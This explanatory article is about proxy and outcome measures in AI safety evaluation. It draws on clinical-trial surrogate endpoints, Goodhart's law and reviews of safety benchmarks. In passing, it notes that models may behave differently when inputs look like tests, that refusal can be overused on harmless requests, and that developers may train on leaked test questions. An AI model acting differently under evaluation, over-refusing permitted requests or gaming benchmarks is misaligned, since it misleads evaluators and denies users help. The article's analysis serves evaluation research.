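# Proxy measures and outcome measures in evaluating the safety of AI systems

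## What proxy measures and outcome measures are

An outcome measure is a count or rating of what happens to people or things because someone uses an AI system, such as injuries, wrong decisions or missed cancers. A proxy measure is what evaluators record instead because it is cheaper, faster or safer to obtain. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that major new models usually come with a scorecard of test results. Those results are mostly proxies. They describe what a model writes, and evaluators would have to find out separately what people do with the writing and whether anyone gets hurt.

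The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University writes in an explainer for policymakers that many of the metrics available for AI safety evaluations are proxies for the actual risk, and therefore imperfect measures of it. In CSET's example, evaluators estimate whether a chatbot would help with a biological attack without carrying one out. They measure whether the model can supply relevant information, for instance, or whether it shortens the time people need to draw up a plan in a controlled, hypothetical exercise.

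The same distinction is used in health care. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, separates process measures, which describe what a provider does, from outcome measures, which describe what happens to the patient. The percentage of people with diabetes whose blood sugar a clinic tests and controls is a process measure. The percentage of patients who die as a result of surgery is an outcome measure. Most publicly reported quality measures are process measures. *Types of Measures Overview*, from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, says there should be a scientific basis for believing that the process, done well, makes the desired outcome more likely. Similarly, an AI system's refusal rate or test score is worth counting as a sign of safety only if there is some reason to think that people fare better when it rises.

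### From the server log to the harm

Proxies differ in how far removed they are from the harm. For example, a general-purpose chatbot sometimes receives messages from people who are thinking about suicide. The outcome that matters is whether those people come to harm, and the chatbot's operator could count things at five distances from that outcome.

Measures of speed and volume are the farthest from the outcome. **Throughput** is the amount of work a system completes in a given time, such as the number of conversations per hour. **Latency** is the delay between a request or event and the system's response, here the wait between a message and the reply. A server logs both without anyone reading the conversation, so they take almost no effort to collect.

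The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* act (2025), as enacted, requires operators of chatbots that meet users' social needs to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they issued a notification referring a user to a crisis service. This volume figure counts something the system did, whether or not anyone contacted the service. It could rise because more people in crisis use the product, because the software that triggers the notices has become more sensitive, or because the product has more users. Operators must also describe their protocols, but the law limits the report to listed items, which don't include the number of conversations in which a referral would have been right. Without that number, the count can't be turned into a rate. A figure like this can stand in for the quality of the replies only if the notices go to the right people and the rest of the reply is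 sound.

Test scores are one step closer to outcomes. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models and score by the same criteria. CSET compares it to an exam. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tests its models with invented messages about suicide and self-harm in three groups: clearly concerning (a person in crisis asks for details of a method), benign (a question about research on suicide prevention) and ambiguous. The model gets a single message with no earlier conversation. Anthropic also leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product normally adds, to see the model's underlying tendencies.

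A **grader** then labels each output as safe, harmful, correct or refused. The grader can be a person or a model, and for large tests it is increasingly another language model. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for measuring AI, advises checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This check is only as reliable as the agreement among the humans. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that even the company's expert clinicians sometimes disagreed about which replies were desirable. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, writes that the industry has not settled how to identify suicidal thoughts or how to respond to them appropriately. A score of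 95% on a distress test therefore depends on the grader and the marking rules used.

A test score indicates how a chatbot behaves in real use only if several conditions hold. The test messages must resemble real ones, which may be indirect or come hours into a conversation. The tested version must be the one people use, including its system prompt. The model must also behave the same way whether or not the input looks like a test, and NAAIMES warns that it may behave differently when it does. Finally, the mix of test cases must match real use. OpenAI picks scenarios for its pre-release tests that are likely to draw out bad replies, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it does not show how often bad replies occur in real use.

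**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. **External validity** is whether results from test conditions carry over to real ones. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record whether each benchmark measures the thing of interest directly, is only related to it in concept, or predicts some later outcome. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which researchers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number, such as a toxicity score, that may fall by half without halving anyone's exposure to harm.

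A **behaviour rate** is how often a model does a given thing in real use. For the chatbot, it might be the share of actual conversations with signs of suicidal thinking in which the reply fell short of the operator's standard. This measure uses real messages instead of artificial ones, but it requires two steps of grading, one to find the relevant conversations and one to judge the replies. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 shows such signs, and that a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will catch 99 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms. OpenAI describes a trade-off between catching more of the relevant conversations and flagging fewer irrelevant ones, and adds that because these events are so rare, even small differences in method can change the reported figures considerably.

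It also doesn't measure what people do after they see a reply. A good reply indicates a good effect only if the person reads it and acts on it roughly as the designers hoped. For example, a chatbot might always offer a helpline number, but the people it talks to might always close the window without calling.

Evaluators can next measure what people decide, such as whether they call the helpline, tell a friend, put the plan off, or look for the method somewhere else. An operator could record clicks on a helpline link or ask users afterwards, and a researcher could compare people who have the chatbot with people who don't. CSET's main distinction is between model safety evaluations, which look only at outputs, and contextual safety evaluations, which look at how models affect user behaviour, decisions or connected systems. **Uplift**, how much better people do at a task with an AI system than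 with other tools alone, is a contextual measure. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety research to make a similar shift, from testing whether a model ever emits dangerous content to testing whether it meaningfully increases the harmful actions its users can perform.

Questionnaire answers are only partial evidence of what people will decide. In a pilot evaluation called ARIA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) had people plan meals with a chatbot and then rate how likely they were to cook what it had recommended. These ratings are closer to the outcome than a score for the recipe, but they don't show whether anyone cooked or ate the meal.

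A person's decision to seek help can serve as a proxy for the outcome only if it leads to that outcome. A helpline they call has to answer, and a friend they turn to has to know what to do. It also matters whether the person would have made the same decision without the chatbot.

The last measure is harm itself, meaning suicide attempts, injuries and deaths among users. Even this count is hard to interpret on its own. AHRQ says that many factors affect an outcome, many of them beyond the provider's control, so analysts of hospital data use statistical models to correct for how sick the patients were to begin with. Similarly, a chatbot that attracts unusually desperate people could have more deaths among its users than a rival even if each of its replies were better. To show that the chatbot caused the harm, as the definition of an outcome measure requires, an evaluator needs to compare its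 users with similar people who used something else or nothing.

A careful test can be more informative than a behaviour rate from a poor detector, even though the behaviour rate is closer to the outcome. But each step that an evaluator skips between the measure and the outcome adds an assumption. Going from a test score to a claim about lives saved requires three assumptions, any of which can fail.

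### Refusals and attacks

Safety reports often include a model's **refusal rate**, the share of requests in a set that it declines to answer. A high rate suggests caution if the requests are dangerous, but if they are harmless, each refusal is a mistake, which evaluators call **over-refusal**. A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate on dangerous ones but be useless, so developers tend to report the two measures together. Anthropic's July 2026 account of the model Claude Opus 5, for example, reports the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests alongside the over-refusal rate on benign ones.

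"Harmless response" is a broader category than "refusal". For example, a distressed user who asks about a method of suicide should not get the method, but a flat "I can't help with that" may be one of the worst ways to withhold it. A reply that leaves the method out and keeps the person talking is harmless, but a strict count of refusals might not include it. Conversely, a grader could pass the flat refusal as safe.

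In its ARIA pilot, NIST defines a guardrail violation to include both kinds of error, releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content. A guardrail is the rule about what an application may and may not share.

The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a grader scores as successful. If testers make 200 attempts and 10 succeed, the rate is 5%. In a questionnaire, NIST asked its red teamers, who were assigned to break the guardrails, for the number of attacks they tried and the number that succeeded. It also asked whether it was obvious when a violation had occurred. This matters because the rate depends on someone noticing the violation. In one ARIA task, television spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so an attack could succeed without harming anyone.

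### Why evaluators use proxies anyway

Some outcomes are so rare that even a large trial may not record any. If a chatbot contributed to a serious injury once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of recording none, and a trial of a million would still have more than a one-in-three chance. A set of difficult test messages can produce dozens of failures in an afternoon, which gives engineers at least something to work on.

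Other outcome measures produce results too late. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while frontier models advance from week to week. By the time a trial of the distress chatbot produced results, the operator might well have replaced the version tested.

Researchers may not provoke some outcomes in order to study them. They cannot push people into a crisis to see how the software responds, or recruit volunteers to build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that studies of dangerous capabilities must therefore use safe substitute tasks, but they want evidence that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone extends the finding to the dangerous one.

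Recording the outcome may also cost too much. A chatbot's operator sees the conversation but not what happens to the user afterwards. To find out, someone would have to obtain consent, follow users up for months and perhaps match them to hospital records. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. NAAIMES warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to choose things that a machine can easily score.

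The drift gets worse when developers start working to improve the score. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) applies this law to language models. The law is especially relevant to a **surrogate**, a term from clinical trials for a proxy that people use to judge whether a change, such as a drug or a new model version, improves the outcome.

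### When the proxy is the outcome

Whether a measure is a proxy depends on the setting. Over-refusal in a laboratory test is a proxy for usefulness, but when a real user asks a harmless question about medication and the system refuses to answer, the refusal is itself an outcome.

Delay is the clearest example of a measure that can be a weak proxy in one system and nearly an outcome measure in another. In a chatbot that drafts letters, an extra half-second of delay is at most weak evidence about the quality of the service. In a car's emergency braking system, it can determine whether the car hits someone. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, and its brakes reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second. If the system starts to brake after 0.2 seconds, the car stops just short of the pedestrian. If it starts after 0.7 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian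 at about 37 km/h. An engineer who shortens the delay in that situation has reduced the harm, and physics is enough to show this, whereas an evaluator of chatbots would have to establish the link between delay and harm by research. This assumes that the system has seen the pedestrian. If it brakes just as promptly for a shadow, with a lorry close behind, a short delay no longer indicates safety, and the engineer again needs a count of crashes.

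## When an improved proxy means an improved outcome

Physics links a car's braking delay to the chance of a collision. Most proxies have no such link to the outcome, so the people who use them have to infer one, usually from a correlation between the two. Medical researchers have long checked these inferences, because they can give a treatment to a random half of a group, measure a proxy such as blood pressure, and later count the deaths.

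### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack develop extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Doctors therefore hoped that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic rhythms. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although nobody had yet run a trial to see whether they reduced deaths.

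The National Institutes of Health paid for that trial. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes heart attack survivors with at least six premature beats per hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on 2,309 patients, using a portable heart monitor to see whether any drug suppressed the premature beats. A drug did so in 1,727 patients (75%). Only those patients entered the main comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned each to an active drug or a placebo without telling patients or doctors which.

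This design favored the proxy, since everyone in the comparison had already shown an improvement in it. But after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

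Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, went back to the trial's database to look for an explanation. They counted sudden deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and cases of new or worsening chest pain, treating all three as signs that the heart muscle had run short of blood. The drug group had 131 of these events and the placebo group had 129, but 55 were fatal in the drug group, against 17 in the placebo group. The drugs may therefore have made episodes fatal that patients would otherwise have survived. Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997), in *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, describe laboratory work that partly fits this account, in which flecainide altered how electrical signals travel through heart tissue that is short of blood. A heart monitor worn on an ordinary day would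 show that the extra beats had gone, but not how the drugs act when the heart runs short of blood.

### Prentice's criteria

Extra heartbeats predict death, so they pass the test most people would apply to a proxy. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter one. A measure counts as a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

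Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. Prentice works with death rates that vary over time, but for an outcome that researchers record once, the two main conditions are:

- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). Knowing the surrogate helps to predict the outcome.
- P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). Once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

*Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) lists four criteria. The list also requires the treatment to affect the surrogate, P(S | T) ≠ P(S), and the outcome, P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y).

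The most important condition is that treatment should add nothing to a prediction of the outcome once the proxy is known, which statisticians write as Y ⊥ T | S. If two heart patients have the same quiet rhythm, one because of flecainide and the other by luck, the condition requires them to have the same chance of dying. If that had been true in the arrhythmia trial, and a quieter rhythm had meant a lower risk, the drug group would have had fewer deaths than the placebo group.

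Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that the condition rules out any direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, and any effect through an unmeasured variable. They consider the condition more plausible for a set of relevant measures than for a single one. This is part of the appeal of a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the outcome from several early measures.

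It can be difficult to decide which cases a proxy should count. Prentice discusses whether researchers could judge breast screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of the number of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the remaining cancers hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that, after an advanced diagnosis, screened women were no more likely to survive than unscreened women. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. The operator of a chatbot would have the same problem in counting "serious failures". A narrow definition would leave out replies that still hurt people. A broad one would count bad replies together with much worse ones, so a new version could change the proportion of each without changing the total.

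Prentice also ties each surrogate to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a refusal rate that worked for comparing two wordings of a system prompt might not work for comparing a model with its retrained successor, because retraining changes much more than whether the model refuses.

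The criteria are also hard to verify. Molenberghs and colleagues explain that researchers test whether the treatment still has an effect after adjusting for the surrogate, and treat finding none as evidence for the surrogate. But a small trial can easily miss an effect that exists. Several statisticians, including Prentice himself, have called the criteria too strict for real situations.

### Why a correlate can mislead

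Fleming and DeMets object that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than correlation. They describe several ways a correlate can fail to meet this requirement, and each has a counterpart in chatbots.

The proxy and the outcome may share a cause without the proxy affecting the outcome. Polite replies might go with sound advice because careful training produces both, in which case training a model only to be polite would not improve its advice. Or the proxy may capture only one of several contributors to harm. A chatbot that stops describing methods of suicide removes one risk, but a user's isolation and drinking remain. The outcome can also improve when the proxy does not. If a new version gets more people to phone a friend, it may prevent harm without changing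 the refusal rate, and an operator who watched only refusals would reject a good change.

Fleming and DeMets give most weight to side effects, where a treatment affects the outcome in a way that nobody intended. They cite Gordon's meta-analysis of 50 randomised trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. The treatments cut cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. A later Scandinavian trial of another drug, simvastatin, found a 25% fall in cholesterol and a 30% fall in total deaths. Cholesterol's value as a surrogate therefore depends on the treatment, and a researcher who knew only that a new drug lowered cholesterol could not have predicted which of these results would follow.

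Even a proxy on the only path to the outcome can exaggerate a benefit if the improvement is too small or too brief to matter. When Fleming and DeMets wrote, early protease inhibitors, a type of HIV drug, were greatly reducing the amount of virus in the blood, but the reductions did not last. A safety update would have the same weakness if users learned to get around it within two weeks.

### The surrogate paradox

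Outcomes can get worse even when a proxy associated with better outcomes improves. Statisticians call this the **surrogate paradox**. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's operator changes the model so that it refuses more requests from distressed users, and does so more curtly.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed users refused | 50% | 90% |
| Harm among refused users | 2% | 4% |
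| Harm among answered users | 5% | 5% |
| Harm among all distressed users | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The overall harm rate, a weighted average, rises from 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.5% before the change to 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 5% = 4.1% afterwards. Refused users come to less harm than answered users in both periods, so an analyst who looked at either period alone would conclude that refusals protect people. Using the earlier figures, the analyst would predict that refusing 90% of users would reduce harm to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%. Among 100,000 distressed users, the analyst would therefore expect 2,300 to be harmed, but the actual number is 4,100, compared with 3,500 under the old model.

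The example breaks Prentice's condition, because harm among refused users depends on which version refused them. Part of the rise from 2% to 4% could occur because the new version also refuses people whom the old one would have answered. But moving people between rows cannot by itself raise the total. If the distressed users are the same sort of people in both periods and nothing else in their lives has changed, the new version must have left some of them worse off.

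*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) lists Prentice's criterion among several standard ones, none of which rules out the surrogate paradox. One reason is that his definition guarantees a link between an effect on the surrogate and an effect on the outcome, but not its direction.

Another invented case shows how this can happen. A grader scores replies for caution from 1 to 3. Harm follows 6% of replies that score 1, 1% of those that score 2 and 3% of those that score 3. These rates are the same for the old and new versions of the system, so the condition holds. The old version gives 20% of its replies at score 1, 70% at score 2 and 10% at score 3, while the new version gives 10%, 20% and 70%. The average score rises from 1.9 to 2.6, but harm also rises, from 2.2% to 2.9%, even though score and harm are negatively correlated within each version. Harm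 rises because most of the new version's replies score 3, which is past the point at which more caution reduces harm.

A change that helps most users can also harm others, and averages can hide that harm. Prentice's criterion applies to whole populations, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example that satisfies the criterion but still produces a version of the surrogate paradox for individuals.

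### Surrogacy across patients and across treatments

Two findings can make a proxy look trustworthy: within one trial, patients with better proxy values have better outcomes, or across many trials, treatments that improve the proxy more also improve the outcome more. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) addressed how to validate proxies with data from several trials, and Molenberghs and colleagues later set out a separate measure for each finding.

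The measure for patients, R²(individual), is the squared correlation between the surrogate and the outcome after adjusting for treatment and trial. For treatments, let α be a treatment's effect on the surrogate in a given trial and β its effect on the outcome. R²(trial) is the share of the variation in β across trials that α and the surrogate's baseline level in each trial together explain. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If R²(trial) is 1, a researcher can calculate the exact effect on the outcome in a new trial from the surrogate alone, provided that the new trial comes from the same population of trials as the earlier ones.

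Someone deciding whether to release a new model version needs to know β. A correlation among users of the present version doesn't establish it, because users who are refused may differ in many ways from users who get answers. For example, the people a chatbot refuses may be mostly curious, while those in real danger phrase their questions so indirectly that they get answers. Refusals would then correlate with less harm even if they had no effect.

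A developer can treat each past update of its model as a trial. Suppose it had tested ten updates, each time assigning users at random to the old or new version and recording both refusals and harm. If harm fell most in the updates that raised refusals most, the developer would have some reason to trust the refusal rate when judging the eleventh. If harm fell in five updates and rose in five, with no relation to the change in refusals, the refusal rate would be useless for choosing between versions, even if it strongly predicted harm among users of any single version.

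A single past update is not enough because it gives only one ratio of β to α. Molenberghs and colleagues note that relying on this ratio means assuming it stays constant from trial to trial, which one trial cannot confirm. The past trials must also resemble the new one. Results from ten updates that adjusted the wording of refusals are of little use for judging an update that gives the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations.

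### Goodhart's law

Even a relation between a proxy and an outcome that has held across many changes can fail once people start working to improve the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such failures, which call for different remedies.

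**Regressional** Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects partly the quality that the evaluator wants and partly luck, so picking the highest score selects for both. Suppose that a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which fail on 5% of dangerous prompts, and tests each on 200 prompts. There is about a 72% chance that the best-scoring version will fail on five prompts or fewer, an apparent rate of 2.5% or less. The developer would then appear to have halved the failure rate, even though all 20 versions are equally safe. If quality and luck both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, about half of any version's lead over the average is real. Testing the winner again on fresh prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

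Fresh prompts don't help with **extremal** Goodhart, in which a relation that holds over the usual range fails outside it. A chatbot that shows a helpline number in one out of ten distressed conversations may well help more people if it shows the number in five out of ten. If it adds the number to every message, people may stop noticing it. Data from the usual range don't show this effect, so the operator has to measure outcomes at the new level.

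In the **causal** variant, people try to improve an outcome by changing a proxy that doesn't cause it. Users who click a link to a helpline may do better than those who don't, because they had already decided to look for help. An operator who makes the helpline page open automatically will record far more visits but possibly no more phone calls. The operator can avoid this mistake by running an experiment that changes the proxy for some users at random and compares their outcomes with those of other users.

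The **adversarial** variant requires someone who knows about the measure and has a different aim from the people using it. If a hospital buys whichever chatbot scores best on a published safety test, a supplier has a reason to train its model on that test's questions, which can raise the score even if the model is no safer. Similarly, if an operator counts messages containing forbidden words, users who want the information will learn to spell the words differently, and the count will fall. Evaluators can keep the questions secret and change them often, but they will have to keep doing so as others adapt.

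A single change can cause more than one of these problems. A developer might choose a version because it scored well by luck on a test whose questions had leaked, and then push its score into a range where nobody had measured outcomes.

### Conditions for a proxy to survive optimisation

Developers can keep optimising a proxy and still improve the outcome if their changes affect people mainly through what the proxy measures. In the braking example, an engineer who shortens the delay and leaves the rest of the car alone meets this condition. A team that retrains a language model to refuse more often generally does not, because the same training can alter the model's tone, its accuracy and its willingness to discuss the subject at all. The team can still use the refusal rate if it checks those other effects separately.

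An improved proxy is most likely to mean an improved outcome when the proxy is an automatic reading of the outcome itself. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) studies AI predictions as stand-ins for medical outcomes. A model that reads tissue samples accurately can replace a pathologist's reading when that reading is the endpoint, because the model only automates how the endpoint is collected. A model that predicts heart failure from an electrical trace of the heart needs more support, because the treatment might change the risk of heart failure without changing the trace. Dean and colleagues add that nobody can test for this in data that lack the outcome, however accurately the model predicted outcomes for untreated patients.

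The developer also needs evidence that changing the proxy changes the outcome. This evidence must come from several changes similar to the one proposed and cover proxy levels as high as the new version will reach. The improvement has to be larger than the noise in the test and appear again on new questions. It should also be difficult for anyone rewarded for a higher score to raise it in some easier way than improving the outcome. Each round of optimisation can weaken the relation between the proxy and the outcome, so the developer has to keep measuring the outcome in at least a sample of cases for as long as the proxy remains a target.

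Few proxies for the safety of language models are likely to meet all of these conditions, but a proxy that falls short can still be useful for deciding what to study next. Fleming and DeMets recommend surrogates for the middle stage of drug testing, where researchers want to know whether a drug is promising enough to justify a large trial. For the final stage, they recommend measuring the true outcome, except in the rare cases where the surrogate's validity is already rigorously established. Similarly, a developer could use test scores to choose two of twenty versions of a model for a trial with users. It would decide in advance which results would lead it to release a version, test it further or drop it.

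## What published AI safety tests measure

A developer who wants to narrow twenty versions of a model down to two can choose from hundreds of published safety tests. Most give the model a fixed list of prompts and count the bad replies.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* sorts 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover and the way they score a model. The reviewers searched conference papers and preprints for safety-related words together with "benchmark", then read the abstracts to remove papers that didn't introduce a safety test. Two reviewers first coded ten benchmarks separately and discussed their differences. Then one reviewer coded each benchmark and another checked the result. They worked in batches, found no new patterns after the first 160 benchmarks, and stopped at 210. They warn that their counts show trends, not precise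 measurements.

| Feature | Benchmarks (out of 210) |
|---|---|
| Covers only risks defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Reports mainly or only a pass/fail proportion | 166 (79%) |
| Uses isolated single-turn exchanges | 143 (68%) |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

The 170 benchmarks in the first row test for documented failures. Another 33 search for new versions of failures that researchers expect, for example by using software to alter a prompt until it gets past the model's safeguards. Five cover problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but rare in safety tests, such as how a model behaves on data unlike its training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Testing for known faults first makes sense, but passing those tests provides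 no evidence about other faults.

A pass/fail proportion counts all failures equally. If one model fails on 10 of 200 prompts by writing mild insults, and another fails on 10 by giving working instructions for a poison, both have a failure rate of 5%. The 36 benchmarks that grade severity often have weak grounds for their levels. Fourteen take them from earlier research, industry standards or usage policies, while the levels in the other 22 come from the designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis.

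The reviewers' "proxy-of-a-proxy" can fail in two ways. The prompts may poorly represent the idea of safety, and the score may poorly represent the replies. One bias test mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits recently. A doctor who consults a chatbot would supply a medical history and ask a different question, so the prompt may reveal little about bias in medicine. A score is also a poor measure when it combines replies that have little in common. The reviewers cite a study in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" included both operational planning and role-play in stories, so a model that improved only on the stories would get a better score.

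Measurement in other fields has fixed reference points, such as the freezing point of water for a thermometer. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, regulation or social standard. The reviewers cite MEDFAIR, a medical benchmark, as a rare case in which researchers linked scores to established measures of clinical performance.

### Weighting a score by what people ask

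A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make the requests in question. A model that answers 5% of dangerous requests will do so far more often if those requests are common. The reviewers therefore propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts about risks that appear in government regulations and company policies. The shares come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), about a million conversations between people and a free service running on OpenAI's models.

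Two of the paper's results, still in its August 2026 version, do not match the formula. For violence and extremism, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but the paper gives 0.0115. For sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, but the paper gives 0.0012. An appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round, with results that match the formula, so the main table has probably swapped them. The last three columns below give the number of requests answered per 100,000 requests of all kinds.

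| Category | Printed refusal rate | Share of requests | As printed | Recomputed | With the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,150 | 150 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 120 | 900 | 1,150 |

Both corrections put sexual content well ahead of violence, the reverse of the printed order. The reviewers' general point still holds despite the error. Although all four refusal rates are between about 0.8 and 1, the model would answer roughly a thousand times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm.

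This is still a count of answers, not harm, because the formula omits severity. In the appendix, DBRX Instruct refuses only 16% of violent requests, so it answers about 660 per 100,000. That is fewer than the 1,150 sexual requests that Claude 3 Haiku answers, but it doesn't mean DBRX's answers are less dangerous. Many of the sexual requests may be for fiction that harms nobody, while a single answer about violence could help with an attack. The formula also omits what users do with an answer and whether they could have found the same thing elsewhere. It assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts on the same subject.

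The shares depend on who used the service. WildChat's users did not need an account, and in a sample of its English conversations, 62% of the opening prompts asked for help with writing, often creative writing. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of users' messages. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same software on ShareGPT, another collection of conversations, it flagged 0.16%. *ShareChat* (2025) reports average toxicity scores from 0.0088 for conversations on Perplexity to 0.0407 for those on Claude. If a service received a tenth as many sexual requests as WildChat, Claude 3 Haiku would answer about 115 per 100,000 instead of 1,150, which is slightly fewer than the number of violent requests it would answer.

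The measured rate of toxicity also depends on the classifier. A second program, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both programs. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one program had flagged, most were toxic, so each program had missed many toxic messages.

The reviewers also try to account for severity by estimating what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright prompts in one benchmark. They multiply this by about 1%, the share of conversations with well-known jailbreaks (prompts that people use to get round a model's restrictions); by 0.2%, the chance that an infringement leads to a legal claim; by 3.65 million requests a year; and by $31,591, a typical damages award. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest order of magnitude, $10,000. Only the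 0.6% comes from the benchmark. They use the 1% as a substitute because they had no reliable estimate of the share of requests that are both jailbreaks and about copyright. The 0.2% is the number of US copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices in a database. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it gives little weight to the few very large awards that would dominate the expected cost.

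Another example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots about their mental health. On test conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies below the reviewers' standard 12.5% of the time. But the reviewers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential burden of harm is about 14 times as large, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. A parent choosing between the two would want to know the rate of substandard replies, while a health department would care more about the total burden. Neither number is a count of injuries, and the estimated burden depends on guesses about how often teenagers have these conversations.

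### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

Weighting a test's score doesn't help if the test doesn't measure what it is named for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in language-model benchmarks of all kinds, including tests of reasoning and coding. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model cut those to 522, and 29 experts read these and kept 445. The experts then answered questions about each paper. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, so differences of a few percentage points in the results mean little.

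About 78% of the papers defined what they aimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give the example of "harmlessness", from tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure.

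Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a lead of 92% to 90% on a test of 200 prompts is more than luck.

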